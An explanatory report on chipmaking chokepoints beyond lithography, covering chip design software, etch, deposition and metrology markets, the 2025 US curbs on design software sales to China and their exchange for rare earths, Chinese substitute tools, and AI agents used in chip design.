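# Chipmaking chokepoints beyond lithography: design software, etch, deposition and metrology tools

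## How chips are designed and made, and who supplies the tools

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries microscopic switches (transistors) and the wiring that joins them. The most advanced chips hold billions of transistors. The firms that design chips and the factories that make them (fabs) depend on software and machines from a small group of suppliers, most of them American, Japanese or Dutch. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, are the best known. Design software, the tools that add and remove material, and the tools that measure the result get less attention, but no one can make an advanced chip without them, and the United States already restricts the sale of many of them to China. How much leverage these tools give matters for trade and security policy and, more speculatively, for bringing countries into an agreement to halt dangerous AI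 development. Leverage here means the ability to change another country's conduct by supplying or withholding an input.

### From design file to finished accelerator

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI accelerators, processors built for the enormous amount of arithmetic that AI models require. It designs the chips but owns no fabs, so it pays a foundry, a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs. The dominant foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, had 71% of world foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2026), a Taiwanese overview of the industry.

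*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides chip design into four stages. Engineers first specify what the chip has to do, then draw up its logic as a schematic of connected components. Next they turn the schematic into a physical layout, with a position for every transistor and wire, and finally they verify that a chip built to this layout would work. Until the 1970s engineers could draw the layout by hand. Chips with billions of components are too complex for that, so electronic design automation (EDA) software does most of the placing and checking. Designers also license ready-made blocks, known as core IP, to avoid redesigning common parts.

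The finished layout goes to a mask maker, which writes it onto a set of photomasks. Each mask is a plate carrying the pattern for one step of manufacture. The fab, meanwhile, starts from a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon on which it will make dozens of accelerators side by side. It builds them up in layers, and a typical layer goes like this:

1. A deposition tool adds a thin film of material over the whole wafer.
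2. A coating machine, called a track, spreads photoresist over the film. Photoresist is a liquid that changes chemically under light.
3. Lithography projects the mask's pattern onto the resist with ultraviolet light, and so settles where the later steps will act. It is the reference case for every other tool because one Dutch firm, ASML, is the only maker of the newest machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and because CSET, in a 2025 analysis of China's toolmakers, still called lithography "the critical chokepoint".
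4. The track develops the resist, washing part of it away and leaving some of the film bare.
5. An etch tool removes the bare film, usually with plasma (an electrically charged gas), while the remaining resist protects the rest.
6. Cleaning tools strip off the used resist and any residue.
7. A polishing tool flattens the surface, so that the next layer starts level. The trade name for this is chemical mechanical planarization, or CMP.
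8. Metrology tools measure the features and inspection tools look for defects, so that engineers can correct a machine or scrap a wafer before spending more on it.

Real sequences are less regular. Sometimes the fab shoots atoms into the silicon at step 5 (ion implantation) to change how it conducts, and it does not polish or measure after every layer. The early layers form the transistors. The later ones form the wiring: the fab etches trenches in an insulator, fills them with copper and polishes away the excess. According to Khan and colleagues, producing a single chip often takes more than 1,000 steps, with 70 or more border crossings before it reaches a customer. Small losses compound over that many steps, so measurement counts as part of production.

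Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and label it in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The number once referred to a physical length on the chip, but it no longer measures any one feature. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy for each operation. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025.

The accelerator is a logic chip, meaning one that computes, but it also needs memory chips. The two main kinds are DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM holds each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. It is fast but loses its data when the power goes off. NAND flash traps the charge, so it keeps data without power and is used for storage. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips with connections running vertically through it, which lets data flow to a processor much faster than from ordinary memory modules. Without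 enough HBM, an AI accelerator spends much of its time waiting for data.

The manufacturer tests the chips on the finished wafer, saws them apart and packages the good ones. An ordinary chip gets a protective case and some contacts, but packaging an accelerator is closer to a second round of fabrication. In TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the processor and its HBM stacks sit side by side on a finely wired base, which sits on a larger substrate. Much of the equipment for this is adapted fabrication equipment, and US and Japanese firms again supply most of it, with 65% and 15% of the market in 2024, according to CSET.

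### The suppliers and their markets

Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) puts sales of wafer-processing equipment at $129 billion in 2025 and expects about $162 billion in 2026. The trade association SEMI (2026) reports $135.1 billion for 2025, but that covers all chipmaking equipment, including machines for testing and packaging. A few months earlier, SEMI had forecast $115.7 billion for wafer-processing equipment alone. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things, and it is reasonable to allow a margin of 10% or more on any such figure.

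The five largest toolmakers are, in order, ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. ASML had $27.5 billion of revenue in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. Among the twenty largest toolmakers by 2024 sales listed in *Semiconductor Supply Chain*, American firms had 43% of combined sales, Japanese firms 27% and Dutch firms 26%, for a total of about 96%. The book prints 20.8% for Japan, but its company rows add up to 27%.

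Market sizes for single classes of tool are harder to pin down, and most of those below are estimates.

| Input | What it does | Leading firms | Home countries | Approximate market, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Lays out and checks a chip design and prepares it for manufacture | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany | $13–20 billion |
| Etch tools | Remove material from chosen places on the wafer | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | United States, Japan | $21 billion (dry etch only) |
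| Deposition and coating tools | Add thin films; spread and develop photoresist | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International, Screen | United States, Japan, Netherlands | $22–23 billion (deposition only) |
| Metrology and inspection tools | Measure features and find defects | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec | United States, Japan | Over $12 billion (KLA alone) |
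| Lithography, for comparison | Prints the pattern | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Netherlands, Japan | Over $27 billion (ASML alone) |

The etch figure is CSET's 2024 figure of $18.5 billion for dry etch (etching with plasma or gas instead of liquid chemicals), increased by 12%, which is SEMI's figure for growth in wafer-processing equipment in 2025. The KLA figure applies the same growth to the company's 2024 sales of roughly $11 billion. The deposition figure, from AnalystView Market Insights' *Semiconductor Deposition Equipment Market* (2026), is the least reliable in the table, and other sellers of market reports publish quite different numbers. Khan and colleagues found that design software contributed 1.5% of the value of the chip supply chain in 2019, compared with 14.9% for fab tools. If that one-to-ten ratio still holds, the design software market is about $13 billion. Counts that include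 licensed design blocks are closer to $20 billion.

Country shares in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, the database behind CSET's figures, are based on the headquarters of a company's ultimate parent, which may not be where the company operates. Mattson Technology, a toolmaker in the United States with a Beijing owner, therefore counts as Chinese. Siemens's chip-design business, formerly Mentor Graphics, is German-owned but located in the United States, so a US regulator can easily impose rules on it.

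### What turns a strong supplier into a chokepoint

A large market share alone does not give a supplier power over its buyers. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Any sovereign state can stop its own exports, but how effective the threat is depends on how much the buyer gains from the trade, and how long and painful the adjustment would be if it had to find another source or go without. Both sides benefit from trade, but they seldom need it equally, and the side that needs it less has more influence.

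Ernest Liu of Princeton and David Yang of Harvard have tested Hirschman's predictions on modern trade data. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). That result concerns trade as a whole, so American power could still lie in a few narrow markets that make up little of the total. Design software, a market worth a tenth of the tool market, would be a good candidate.

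In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how chokepoints arise. They describe the world economy as networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than anyone else. These hubs form without anyone planning them, because newcomers attach themselves to whoever is already well connected, large providers have lower costs, and a firm at the centre learns more from its many customers than its rivals can from their few. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. It can also shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send payment instructions. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without access to it could hardly do international business.

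Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet, and they offer only what they call anecdotal evidence for supply chains. Part of their mechanism clearly fits chip tools, since toolmakers learn from their customers and gain from scale. But a fab buys an etch machine and keeps it, while SWIFT is a service that banks use every day. Khan and colleagues use "chokepoints" for items that advanced chips require, that only the United States and its allies produce, and in which China is weak. That fairly describes the situation at one moment but doesn't account for time. The most useful definition here keeps Hirschman's point about adjustment by treating a chokepoint as an input that a few suppliers control and that a buyer cannot soon replace or do without.

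Five tests follow from it.

1. How concentrated is supply? With one or a few hubs, a government can close off a whole network by acting on a handful of firms. The answer depends on how finely one slices the market. Tokyo Electron had 23% of world sales of dry etch tools in 2025 and 91% of sales of the tracks that coat and develop resist, according to the equity-research firm ENVALITH. Within dry etch, tools for conducting materials came mainly from American firms and tools for insulating materials mainly from Tokyo Electron in the data of about 2021 used by Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*.

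2. How many governments must agree? Where hubs lie in several jurisdictions, Farrell and Newman note, the states concerned may have to act together. For most chipmaking tools this supplier coalition is the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Each member also needs a law that lets it act. Farrell and Newman's counterexample is the internet, where the United States could compel companies to hand over data but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

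3. How long does replacement take? Concentration is a poor guide to this. Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the robots that move wafers about, in Lin's data, yet the technology is fairly simple and five other countries or territories, China among them, already made some. Denial also sets people to work on substitutes. Before the First World War Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. Farrell and Newman expect hubs to hold their place over the short to medium term. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose more optimistic account of interdependence they dispute, expected the imbalances to shrink as others filled the gaps. For chip tools the two views are really predictions about how fast Chinese suppliers improve, and CSET judges that export controls have themselves sped those suppliers up by pushing Chinese fabs to buy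 from them and develop tools with them.

4. Does the buyer need continuing supply, or can it live off what it has? A bank that loses SWIFT loses it that day. A fab that can buy no more etch tools still has the old ones, and goes on making chips for as long as it can find spare parts and people to service them. Withholding new machines therefore limits expansion and the move to newer nodes long before it touches existing output. Software could fall on either side of this line. A licence can expire, but Lin points out that software and licensed designs are easier to transfer than physical equipment, which makes them harder to control over the long term.

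5. What does withholding cost the supplier? Mainland China accounted for 34.5% of world demand for wafer-fab equipment in 2025 by Yole Group's count, or roughly $44 billion. Chinese toolmakers already take part of that, and much of the rest is revenue from which the American, Japanese and Dutch firms pay for research on their next machines. A government that stops the sales can expect its own companies to object, more loudly the longer the ban lasts, and a coalition has to hold together while some of its members lose more than others.

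## Chip design software: what it does and why three firms dominate

Nobody could lay out an advanced AI chip without electronic design automation (EDA) software. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that AMD's MI455X, a recent AI accelerator, has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic chips. A person placing one transistor per second without stopping would need about 10,000 years to lay it out. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most EDA software.

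### From description to tape-out

Engineers start designing a chip by writing code, usually in a language called SystemVerilog. The code describes which numbers move from one register (a tiny memory) to another on each tick of the chip's clock, and what arithmetic happens on the way. It is called register transfer level code, or RTL, and does not mention transistors. Wong and colleagues estimate that a design team writes only 20–30% of it from scratch and reuses or licenses the rest.

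A simulator then runs the RTL on a set of test inputs, before any hardware exists, and lists the cases where the design gave a wrong answer. Engineers can't test every input, because even a circuit that only adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^38. Instead, they define which inputs are legal, let the software generate millions of random cases, and track which parts of the design the tests have exercised. For small critical blocks they use formal verification, in which a program proves that a property holds for every input. Simulation is too slow to start an operating system on a whole chip, so large companies also buy emulators, which are cabinets of special hardware that imitate the unfinished chip and run about 1,000 times faster than simulation. Verification takes up to 70% of a project's effort.

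Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The synthesis tool takes as input the RTL code, targets for speed, area and power, and a standard cell library, which is a catalogue of ready-drawn gates for the foundry's process. The library for TSMC's 2 nm process has tens of thousands of entries because each gate comes in many versions that trade speed against size and leakage. The tool tries thousands of alternatives. An equivalence checker then proves that the netlist and the RTL compute the same thing.

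Before placement and routing, nothing in the design has a position. The placement and routing tool takes the netlist and the outline of each gate, positions every gate, and routes every connection through as many as 19 layers of metal. *How a chip is designed*, an online introduction, describes this as a loop of generating, checking and regenerating. Moving one gate lengthens some wires and shortens others, which changes the timing of every path through that gate, so the tool has to repeat the loop. According to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, it does so dozens of times over two to three months.

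Next come timing and power. An extraction program works out the resistance and capacitance of every wire from its shape, and a timing analyser adds up the delays. For a single path the condition is simple:

clock period ≥ delay through the gates + delay along the wires + setup time

Setup time is how long a signal must hold steady before a register captures it. At 5 GHz, the clock period is 0.2 nanoseconds. A person could check one path, but a large chip has a vast number of them, and each must pass at several voltages and temperatures and with transistors that came out faster or slower than planned. Designers checked 5–7 combinations of these conditions at 28 nm and check 20–30 or more at 3 nm. Power analysis uses the same wire data to find places where the voltage sags too far or where the current would slowly wear a wire away. Timing and power analysis each produce a list of things to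 fix.

Physical verification checks the layout against the netlist, to catch missing or accidental connections, and against the foundry's rules on widths, spacings and densities. At 3 nm there are more than 25,000 rules. Engineers call these last checks on timing, power and layout "sign-off". Once the design passes, the company exports it in a standard format and sends it to the foundry. This step is called tape-out because the files once travelled on magnetic tape. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a set of leading-edge masks costs $40 million, and that if a mistake found after tape-out forces a second attempt, it costs $50–100 million and takes 6–12 months.

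Foundries also need the same vendors' software to adjust mask patterns for optical distortion and to simulate new transistors before making any. Synopsys's Sentaurus is the dominant program for simulating transistors, so a cut-off would affect the development of new manufacturing processes as well as chip design.

### Shares of the world and Chinese markets

Kundojjala and colleagues give the three firms more than 85% of the world market. They put 2025 revenue at $8 billion for Synopsys, $5.3 billion for Cadence and $2.2–2.5 billion for Siemens EDA, out of about $18 billion, or roughly 44%, 29% and 13%. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, gives a lower combined share for 2024, with Synopsys at 31%, Cadence at 30% and Siemens at 13%. Part of the difference comes from Synopsys's purchase of Ansys in July 2025. Ansys makes software for simulating heat, stress and airflow in all kinds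 of products, so the 44% overstates Synopsys's share of chip design software. The market is also growing quickly. SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue* gives that figure for the first quarter of 2026 alone, though it includes licensed circuit blocks and services.

The three firms together have more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). TrendForce estimates that Chinese suppliers had passed 10% by 2024. Published shares for each firm are hard to find, but company accounts allow a rough comparison of Synopsys and Cadence. Synopsys made about $850 million in China in fiscal 2025, or about 12% of its $7.05 billion revenue. Cadence expects to make a similar amount there in 2026, $710–780 million, or 12–13% of about $6 billion. But Synopsys's sales in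 China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22% in fiscal 2025, while Cadence's beat its own forecast.

The shares by type of tool look quite different from the totals.

| Step | Leading product and share | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS, 45–50% | Cadence Xcelium, 40–45% |
| Emulation | Cadence Palladium, 55–60% | Synopsys ZeBu, 35–40% |
| Logic synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler, 84–85% | Cadence Genus |
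| Placement and routing | Split between Synopsys and Cadence | |
| Timing analysis | Synopsys PrimeTime, over 90% | Cadence Tempus |
| Physical verification | Siemens Calibre, over 85% | Synopsys IC Validator, Cadence Pegasus |

All the percentages come from Kundojjala and colleagues. Siemens is the smallest of the three by revenue, but it sells the program whose checks nearly every advanced layout has to pass before manufacture. A designer who lost access to just one of the three would be in serious trouble.

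### Why customers stay

A foundry gives its customers a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that design software can read. The files describe what the foundry's process can make, but not how the foundry makes it. The kit contains the outlines of the standard cells, tables of their speed and power use, mathematical models of the transistors, formulas for the resistance and capacitance of wires, and the design rules. Some of these files follow common formats that any program can read. The rule files for sign-off are less portable, because a foundry writes and tests them for a particular tool.

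The kit also changes while the process is under development. Version 0.1 is based only on simulation, version 0.5 includes measurements from early test wafers, and version 1.0 is ready for production. The kit for Intel's 18A process reached version 0.3 in September 2022 and 1.0 in July 2024, and the first product followed in January 2026. Foundries work on the kits with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens about 24 months before production so that these firms can adapt their tools, which means a software firm without early access starts roughly two years late.

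Certification adds to this lock-in. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require layouts to pass Calibre before tape-out, and ABI Research notes that TSMC worked with the same three vendors again in September 2025 to certify its latest design flows. Foundries have good reason to be conservative, because they know from many earlier chips how well Calibre's results match what their factories can make, and a wrong pass wastes a set of masks. But each foundry decides which tools to certify. SMIC, China's largest foundry, is free to certify a Chinese tool, so certification locks in a Chinese company much more tightly if it manufactures at TSMC than if it manufactures at home.

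Synopsys and Cadence also license circuit blocks, such as the interfaces through which a processor exchanges data with memory and other chips. AI accelerators depend on very fast interfaces. The vendor has to rework a block for every manufacturing process, and a block delivered as a finished layout is useless at any other foundry. Developing an interface in-house takes a dedicated team, which must then prove that the interface meets the industry standard.

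Emulators create a different kind of dependence, more like dependence on a factory tool. A company with $50 million of Cadence's Palladium machines depreciates them over five to seven years. In that time, it accumulates millions of lines of test code written for them, and its engineers learn how to find faults only on that system.

People tend to stick with the tools they know at every step of chip design. An existing EDA tool is difficult to replace, according to an industry interview published by SEMI, and renewal figures support this. More than 95% of customers keep their core tools each year, and more than 99% keep their sign-off and analog design tools. The steps also depend on one another, so a team that changes its synthesis tool has to redo placement, routing and all the checks that follow.

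Mergers give some idea of how long it takes to switch design software. When a chip company buys another that uses a different vendor's tools, it moves the new engineers to the tools it already uses. Kundojjala and colleagues say this takes two to three years because teams cannot change tools in the middle of a project. Since these engineers move to mature tools with the new vendor's full support, and a Chinese company would be moving to less mature ones, two to three years is better treated as a minimum.

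### What stops working after a cut-off, and when

Customers once bought design software outright and could keep using an old version indefinitely. Between about 2005 and 2015, vendors moved them to fixed-term licences, so a customer who stops paying now loses access. In principle, vendors can therefore cut off a customer's design software, whereas a customer who has bought an etch machine still has the machine.

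A cut-off would not affect the factories on the first day, because they already have their masks and the finished designs are files on the customer's own computers. Installed software normally checks a licence key on a server at the customer's site and keeps running until the key expires. Support, downloads, bug fixes and anything that runs on the vendor's own servers would end immediately. Vendors can evidently go further. After the US curbs of May to July 2025, Synopsys had to work on restoring its Chinese customers' access to some products, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* (2025).

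The serious damage begins as licence keys expire, over months or a few years depending on the contract. Teams in mid-project suffer most, because a design that has been through synthesis but not sign-off has to be finished with other tools, which means repeating much of the work. Companies keep their emulators, but these need software licences too, which cost $2–3 million a year for each Palladium system. A company that sees the cut-off coming can limit the damage by renewing early and rushing its current designs to tape-out.

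New nodes cause the longest-lasting problem. Vendors add functions with each generation, such as routing that accounts for multi-patterning (printing fine features in several exposures) at 7 nm and support for power lines on the back of the wafer at 2 nm. A copy that no longer gets updates lacks the later functions. This matters less if controls on lithography and other factory tools hold Chinese foundries near 7 nm, because a version from 2020 already handles most of what they can print, and the foundries can write their rule files for that version. Withholding software therefore has the most effect when Chinese manufacturing is advancing despite the other controls.

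Software is also the only input here that people can copy. Anyone who defeats the licence check on one copy can install it on any number of servers, and if those servers are offline the vendor will probably never find out. Vendors take this seriously; in 2019 Synopsys sued AzurEngine, a chip designer in Zhuhai, in a US court over allegedly counterfeit keys. Unlicensed users get no bug fixes and no help with a new PDK, and they cannot copy an emulator. A company that sells abroad or manufactures at TSMC also risks a lawsuit, but a state-backed programme already under embargo has much less to lose. There are no good figures on how common such copies are in Chinese chip design. It seems safest to assume that any determined buyer would keep roughly the capability of the last version it could get, so most of the leverage comes from control over future versions.

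Huawei is the closest thing to a test of how much losing access to design software matters. The United States put the company on its Entity List in May 2019, which cut it off from American technology, including design software. In August 2023 Huawei still released a phone with a new processor of its own design, made by SMIC at 7 nm. Huawei had also lost TSMC as its manufacturer, so the four-year gap can't be attributed to the loss of software alone. In July 2025 Ryan Fedasiuk, a former China adviser at the US State Department cited by Tom's Hardware, described design software as one of the last foreign technologies that companies like Huawei could still get, and said Huawei relied on it for its next processors. If he is right, Huawei kept designing processors through six years of restrictions but still depended on foreign tools to do so.

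### Chinese and open-source substitutes

Synopsys's management has told investors that "the companies we cannot sell to are looking for alternatives", typically from local suppliers. Empyrean Technology, the largest of these suppliers, is strongest in tools for display panels and for analog circuits, which handle continuous signals such as sound and radio. AI accelerators are mostly digital, and Empyrean's digital tools have gaps in the middle of the design flow. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) lists verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation as the gaps that its latest deals are meant to fill. One deal is for a controlling stake in Easy-Logic, a specialist in logic optimisation, for about $32.9 million (Li, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps*, 2026). An earlier attempt to buy Xpeedic, another Chinese design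 software firm, failed.

TrendForce reports that Empyrean spent 365 million yuan (a little over $50 million) on research and development in one reporting period, or 73% of its revenue. Synopsys spends about $2.4 billion a year, or about 34% of its revenue. Even if Empyrean's figure covers only six months, Synopsys outspends it by more than twenty to one.

Other Chinese firms cover single parts of the flow. Primarius makes transistor models and circuit simulators. Foundries need these to write a PDK, and memory designers use them heavily. UniVista and X-Epic make simulators and emulation hardware for verification. Qiyunfang, a subsidiary of the toolmaker SiCarrier, introduced two products in 2025 for drawing circuit diagrams and laying out circuit boards. Neither replaces any of the tools used for the layout or sign-off of an advanced chip.

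Huawei has been trying to join such pieces together. In 2023 Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, said that Huawei and Chinese software firms had developed tools for chips at 14 nm and above. In November 2026 the company presented Tao EDA, a chain of Chinese tools it had used on a chip project. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) describes the two main programs, both from Phlexing, a firm in Hangzhou. GloryEX extracts the resistance and capacitance of the wires, and GloryBolt checks whether the power supply holds up across the chip. Both are used in sign-off, where foreign products are most entrenched. Huawei and Phlexing have also been developing a PDK together since 2024. The Chinese news report *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (凤凰网, 2026) lists 27 new product features from the partnership in 2025, 37 in 2026 and 30 planned for 2027.

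Phlexing's chairman, He Qing, called this the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain. Reports of the event do not name the chip or its node, so it is hard to tell how advanced the tool chain is. A chain that works at 28 nm would be useful but not surprising, while one for 5 nm would remove much of the leverage that design software gives. Huang Yu, Huawei's chief scientist for chip design software, sounds cautious. He described design tools as the greatest challenge in the company's chip plans, according to 中华网's *华为携手行芯推出“韬EDA” 推动国产芯片设计工具发展* (2026).

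New design software is more urgent because Huawei plans to make up for its lack of advanced lithography by stacking circuits vertically and shortening signal paths. Old copies of foreign tools will not help much with that. Cao (2026) reports in *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* that Empyrean has released Argus, a physical verification platform for stacked chips, and that Peking University has a prototype design tool for them. Analysts still expect catching up to be hard, but stacked design is a newer field, so the incumbents have had less time to build an advantage.

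Anyone can download the open-source alternatives, so no government can withhold them. OpenROAD performs the whole sequence from RTL to finished layout, but it lacks access to modern processes because foundries release open process design kits (PDKs) only for old ones. The best known, SKY130, describes a 130 nm process more than 20 years old. A Chinese foundry could overcome this limit by adapting its own kit to OpenROAD. For now, Synopsys's and Cadence's placement and routing tools handle virtually every chip at advanced nodes.

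Chinese suppliers can probably support complete designs at 28 nm and above and, with more effort, at 14 nm. Kundojjala and colleagues confirm that these suppliers are winning customers at mature nodes. At 7 nm and below, the suppliers have credible products for some steps, particularly circuit simulation and wire extraction, but they are weak in synthesis and in placement and routing, and their sign-off tools have been tested on few production chips.

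### Whether AI speeds up replacement

In March 2026 a startup called Verkor showed that an AI agent could take a processor from a short brief to a finished layout. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the agent started with a 219-word specification for a simple processor core, manuals and a reference simulator. It wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then wrote the RTL and the tests. When the results differed from the reference simulator's, it searched the signal records for the cause. In one case it found that the processor was still executing instructions it should have discarded after a jump. It then used timing reports to rework the multiplier and other slow parts, and produced the layout with OpenROAD. The whole process took 12 hours without human help.

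The core runs at 1.48 GHz, short of its 1.6 GHz target. By Krishna and colleagues' own comparison, it performs about as well as a cheap laptop processor from 2011. Without its cache it covers 2,809 square micrometres, so about 300,000 of them would fit on the largest chip that a lithography machine can expose at once. The team used ASAP7, an academic PDK that imitates a 7 nm process but that no factory runs, so the clock speed is a prediction by the software.

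Harder projects followed within months. In May 2026 Verkor reported that a second version of its agent had built an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours. *CHIA* (2026), which presents an open-source framework for such research, cites Verkor's paper. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents extended a basic core and tested it on an FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure. The recorded work included 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and 4 runs on the physical board. GPT or Claude models coordinated the project in some configurations, and a small Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, did much of the implementation. People still set the goals and approved the results. *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) covers out-of-order cores, the more complicated kind used in modern phones and servers.

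These agents replace engineers' hours much more than they replace software. They use the same simulators and layout tools as engineers, but more often. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that AI features can triple or quintuple a project's use of licensed computing. Agents could therefore make Chinese design teams more productive but also more dependent on their tool suppliers, unless the teams build their methods around open or Chinese software from the start, as Verkor did with OpenROAD.

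Replacement gets faster only if AI improves the tools themselves, and work on that has started. In *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026), coding agents rewrite parts of OpenROAD so that it produces better layouts. Empyrean says its AI agents have cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026). Beijing's city authorities plan to apply AI throughout chip design and production, according to Li's *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging* (2026). The incumbents are using AI too. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey of the field, lists agent products from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

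Kundojjala and colleagues argue that no newcomer can write a full set of design tools from scratch. Their example is Mentor Graphics, which Siemens later bought. Mentor was the largest vendor in the late 1980s and then tried to rewrite its entire product line. The new release came out years late and full of bugs, and Mentor never regained first place. The argument was good when people had to write every line, but it is weaker now that coding agents can do much of the writing and a newcomer can start from OpenROAD.

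AI probably helps more with tools whose output is easy to check. In synthesis, an equivalence checker can prove whether the netlist is right, so an agent can try thousands of changes to the synthesis program and keep those that give smaller or faster circuits. Placement and routing is similar, as long as a trustworthy timing analyser can score the results. Sign-off software can only be checked against finished chips, so its developers have to compare its predictions with measurements from real wafers, for each process, and correct the software where the two disagree. First silicon takes 8–12 weeks to come back after tape-out, and better coding agents don't shorten that wait.

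## The 2025 US curbs on chip design software for China

In August 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first US control on a kind of chip design software rather than on a particular customer. Vendors need a licence to send China software specially designed to turn RTL into a layout for chips with gate-all-around transistors, or to tune the power and timing of those chips. In these transistors, the gate (the electrode that switches the current) surrounds the channel on every side, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) notes that Samsung introduced them at 3 nm and TSMC at 2 nm.

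The rule implemented a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls. The rule had little effect on Chinese designers at first. No Chinese foundry could make gate-all-around chips in volume, so designers needed the software only for chips they planned to have made abroad. Most other design software stayed on sale, except to military users and to organisations on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

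### The letters of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 BIS went much further, writing to Cadence and Siemens to require a licence for design software and related technology whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Cadence's filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*, lists two entries on the US control list, 3D991 and 3E991. These cover ordinary design software, which most Chinese customers had been able to buy without a licence. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk" of military use.

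On 28 May, Synopsys (2025) reported its quarterly results and reaffirmed its revenue guidance for the year. It received its letter the next day, a few days after the others, and suspended the guidance. Its shares lost more than 10% in two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025). Trivium China's *Synopsys halts China sales amid uncertainty over EDA export controls* (2025) reported that the company also stopped selling in China, although the exact scope of the restrictions was still unclear.

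BIS has long sent "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement only on the company that receives them. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that these letters traditionally named particular customers, whereas the 2025 letters treated the whole of China as a diversion risk. A letter needs no public rule-making, so BIS can send or withdraw one in a day, which is convenient in a negotiation. Companies that don't receive a letter can keep selling, but this hardly mattered because three firms held most of the market.

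Siemens's US-based chip design business also complied. Hemmelgarn (2025) announced in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* on 4 June that the company had restricted access to the listed software and technology. Washington therefore cut China off from all three vendors without asking any ally to act.

### The exchange for rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in car motors and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them, and foreign carmakers soon warned of shortages. The two governments agreed a tariff truce in Geneva in May.

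Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the software ban as a response to slow rare-earth approvals, which Washington thought violated the spirit of the Geneva agreement. Kirkland & Ellis had made the same connection while the ban was in force and suggested that BIS might retract the letters if relations improved.

Trump and Xi Jinping spoke by phone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London a few days later, but the ban stayed in place. On 27 June China's commerce ministry announced terms under which China would review and approve export applications and the United States would cancel certain restrictions, according to Caixin's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July. Synopsys began restoring access at once, as did Cadence, according to TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected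 customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. On 3 July Hemmelgarn announced that Siemens had restored full access and resumed sales and support. The ban lasted 40 days for Cadence and Siemens and 34 for Synopsys.

It is hard to say how much the software curbs contributed to the deal, because Washington also held up exports of ethane and jet-engine parts in the same weeks and released them at about the same time. China kept its licensing system and only promised approvals, so it could slow them again later.

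### What the ban cost customers and vendors

Kirkland & Ellis noted that the letters did not affect software already installed in China but prohibited updates, patches and other services. A source at a Chinese chip design company told Caixin on 29 May that Cadence's software and Siemens's Calibre could no longer be downloaded, while Synopsys's software still could. Projects that had not yet begun seem to have suffered most. Sassine Ghazi, the chief executive of Synopsys, said in September that the restrictions had "disrupted design starts in China". He did not say how many design starts were disrupted or how long the delays lasted.

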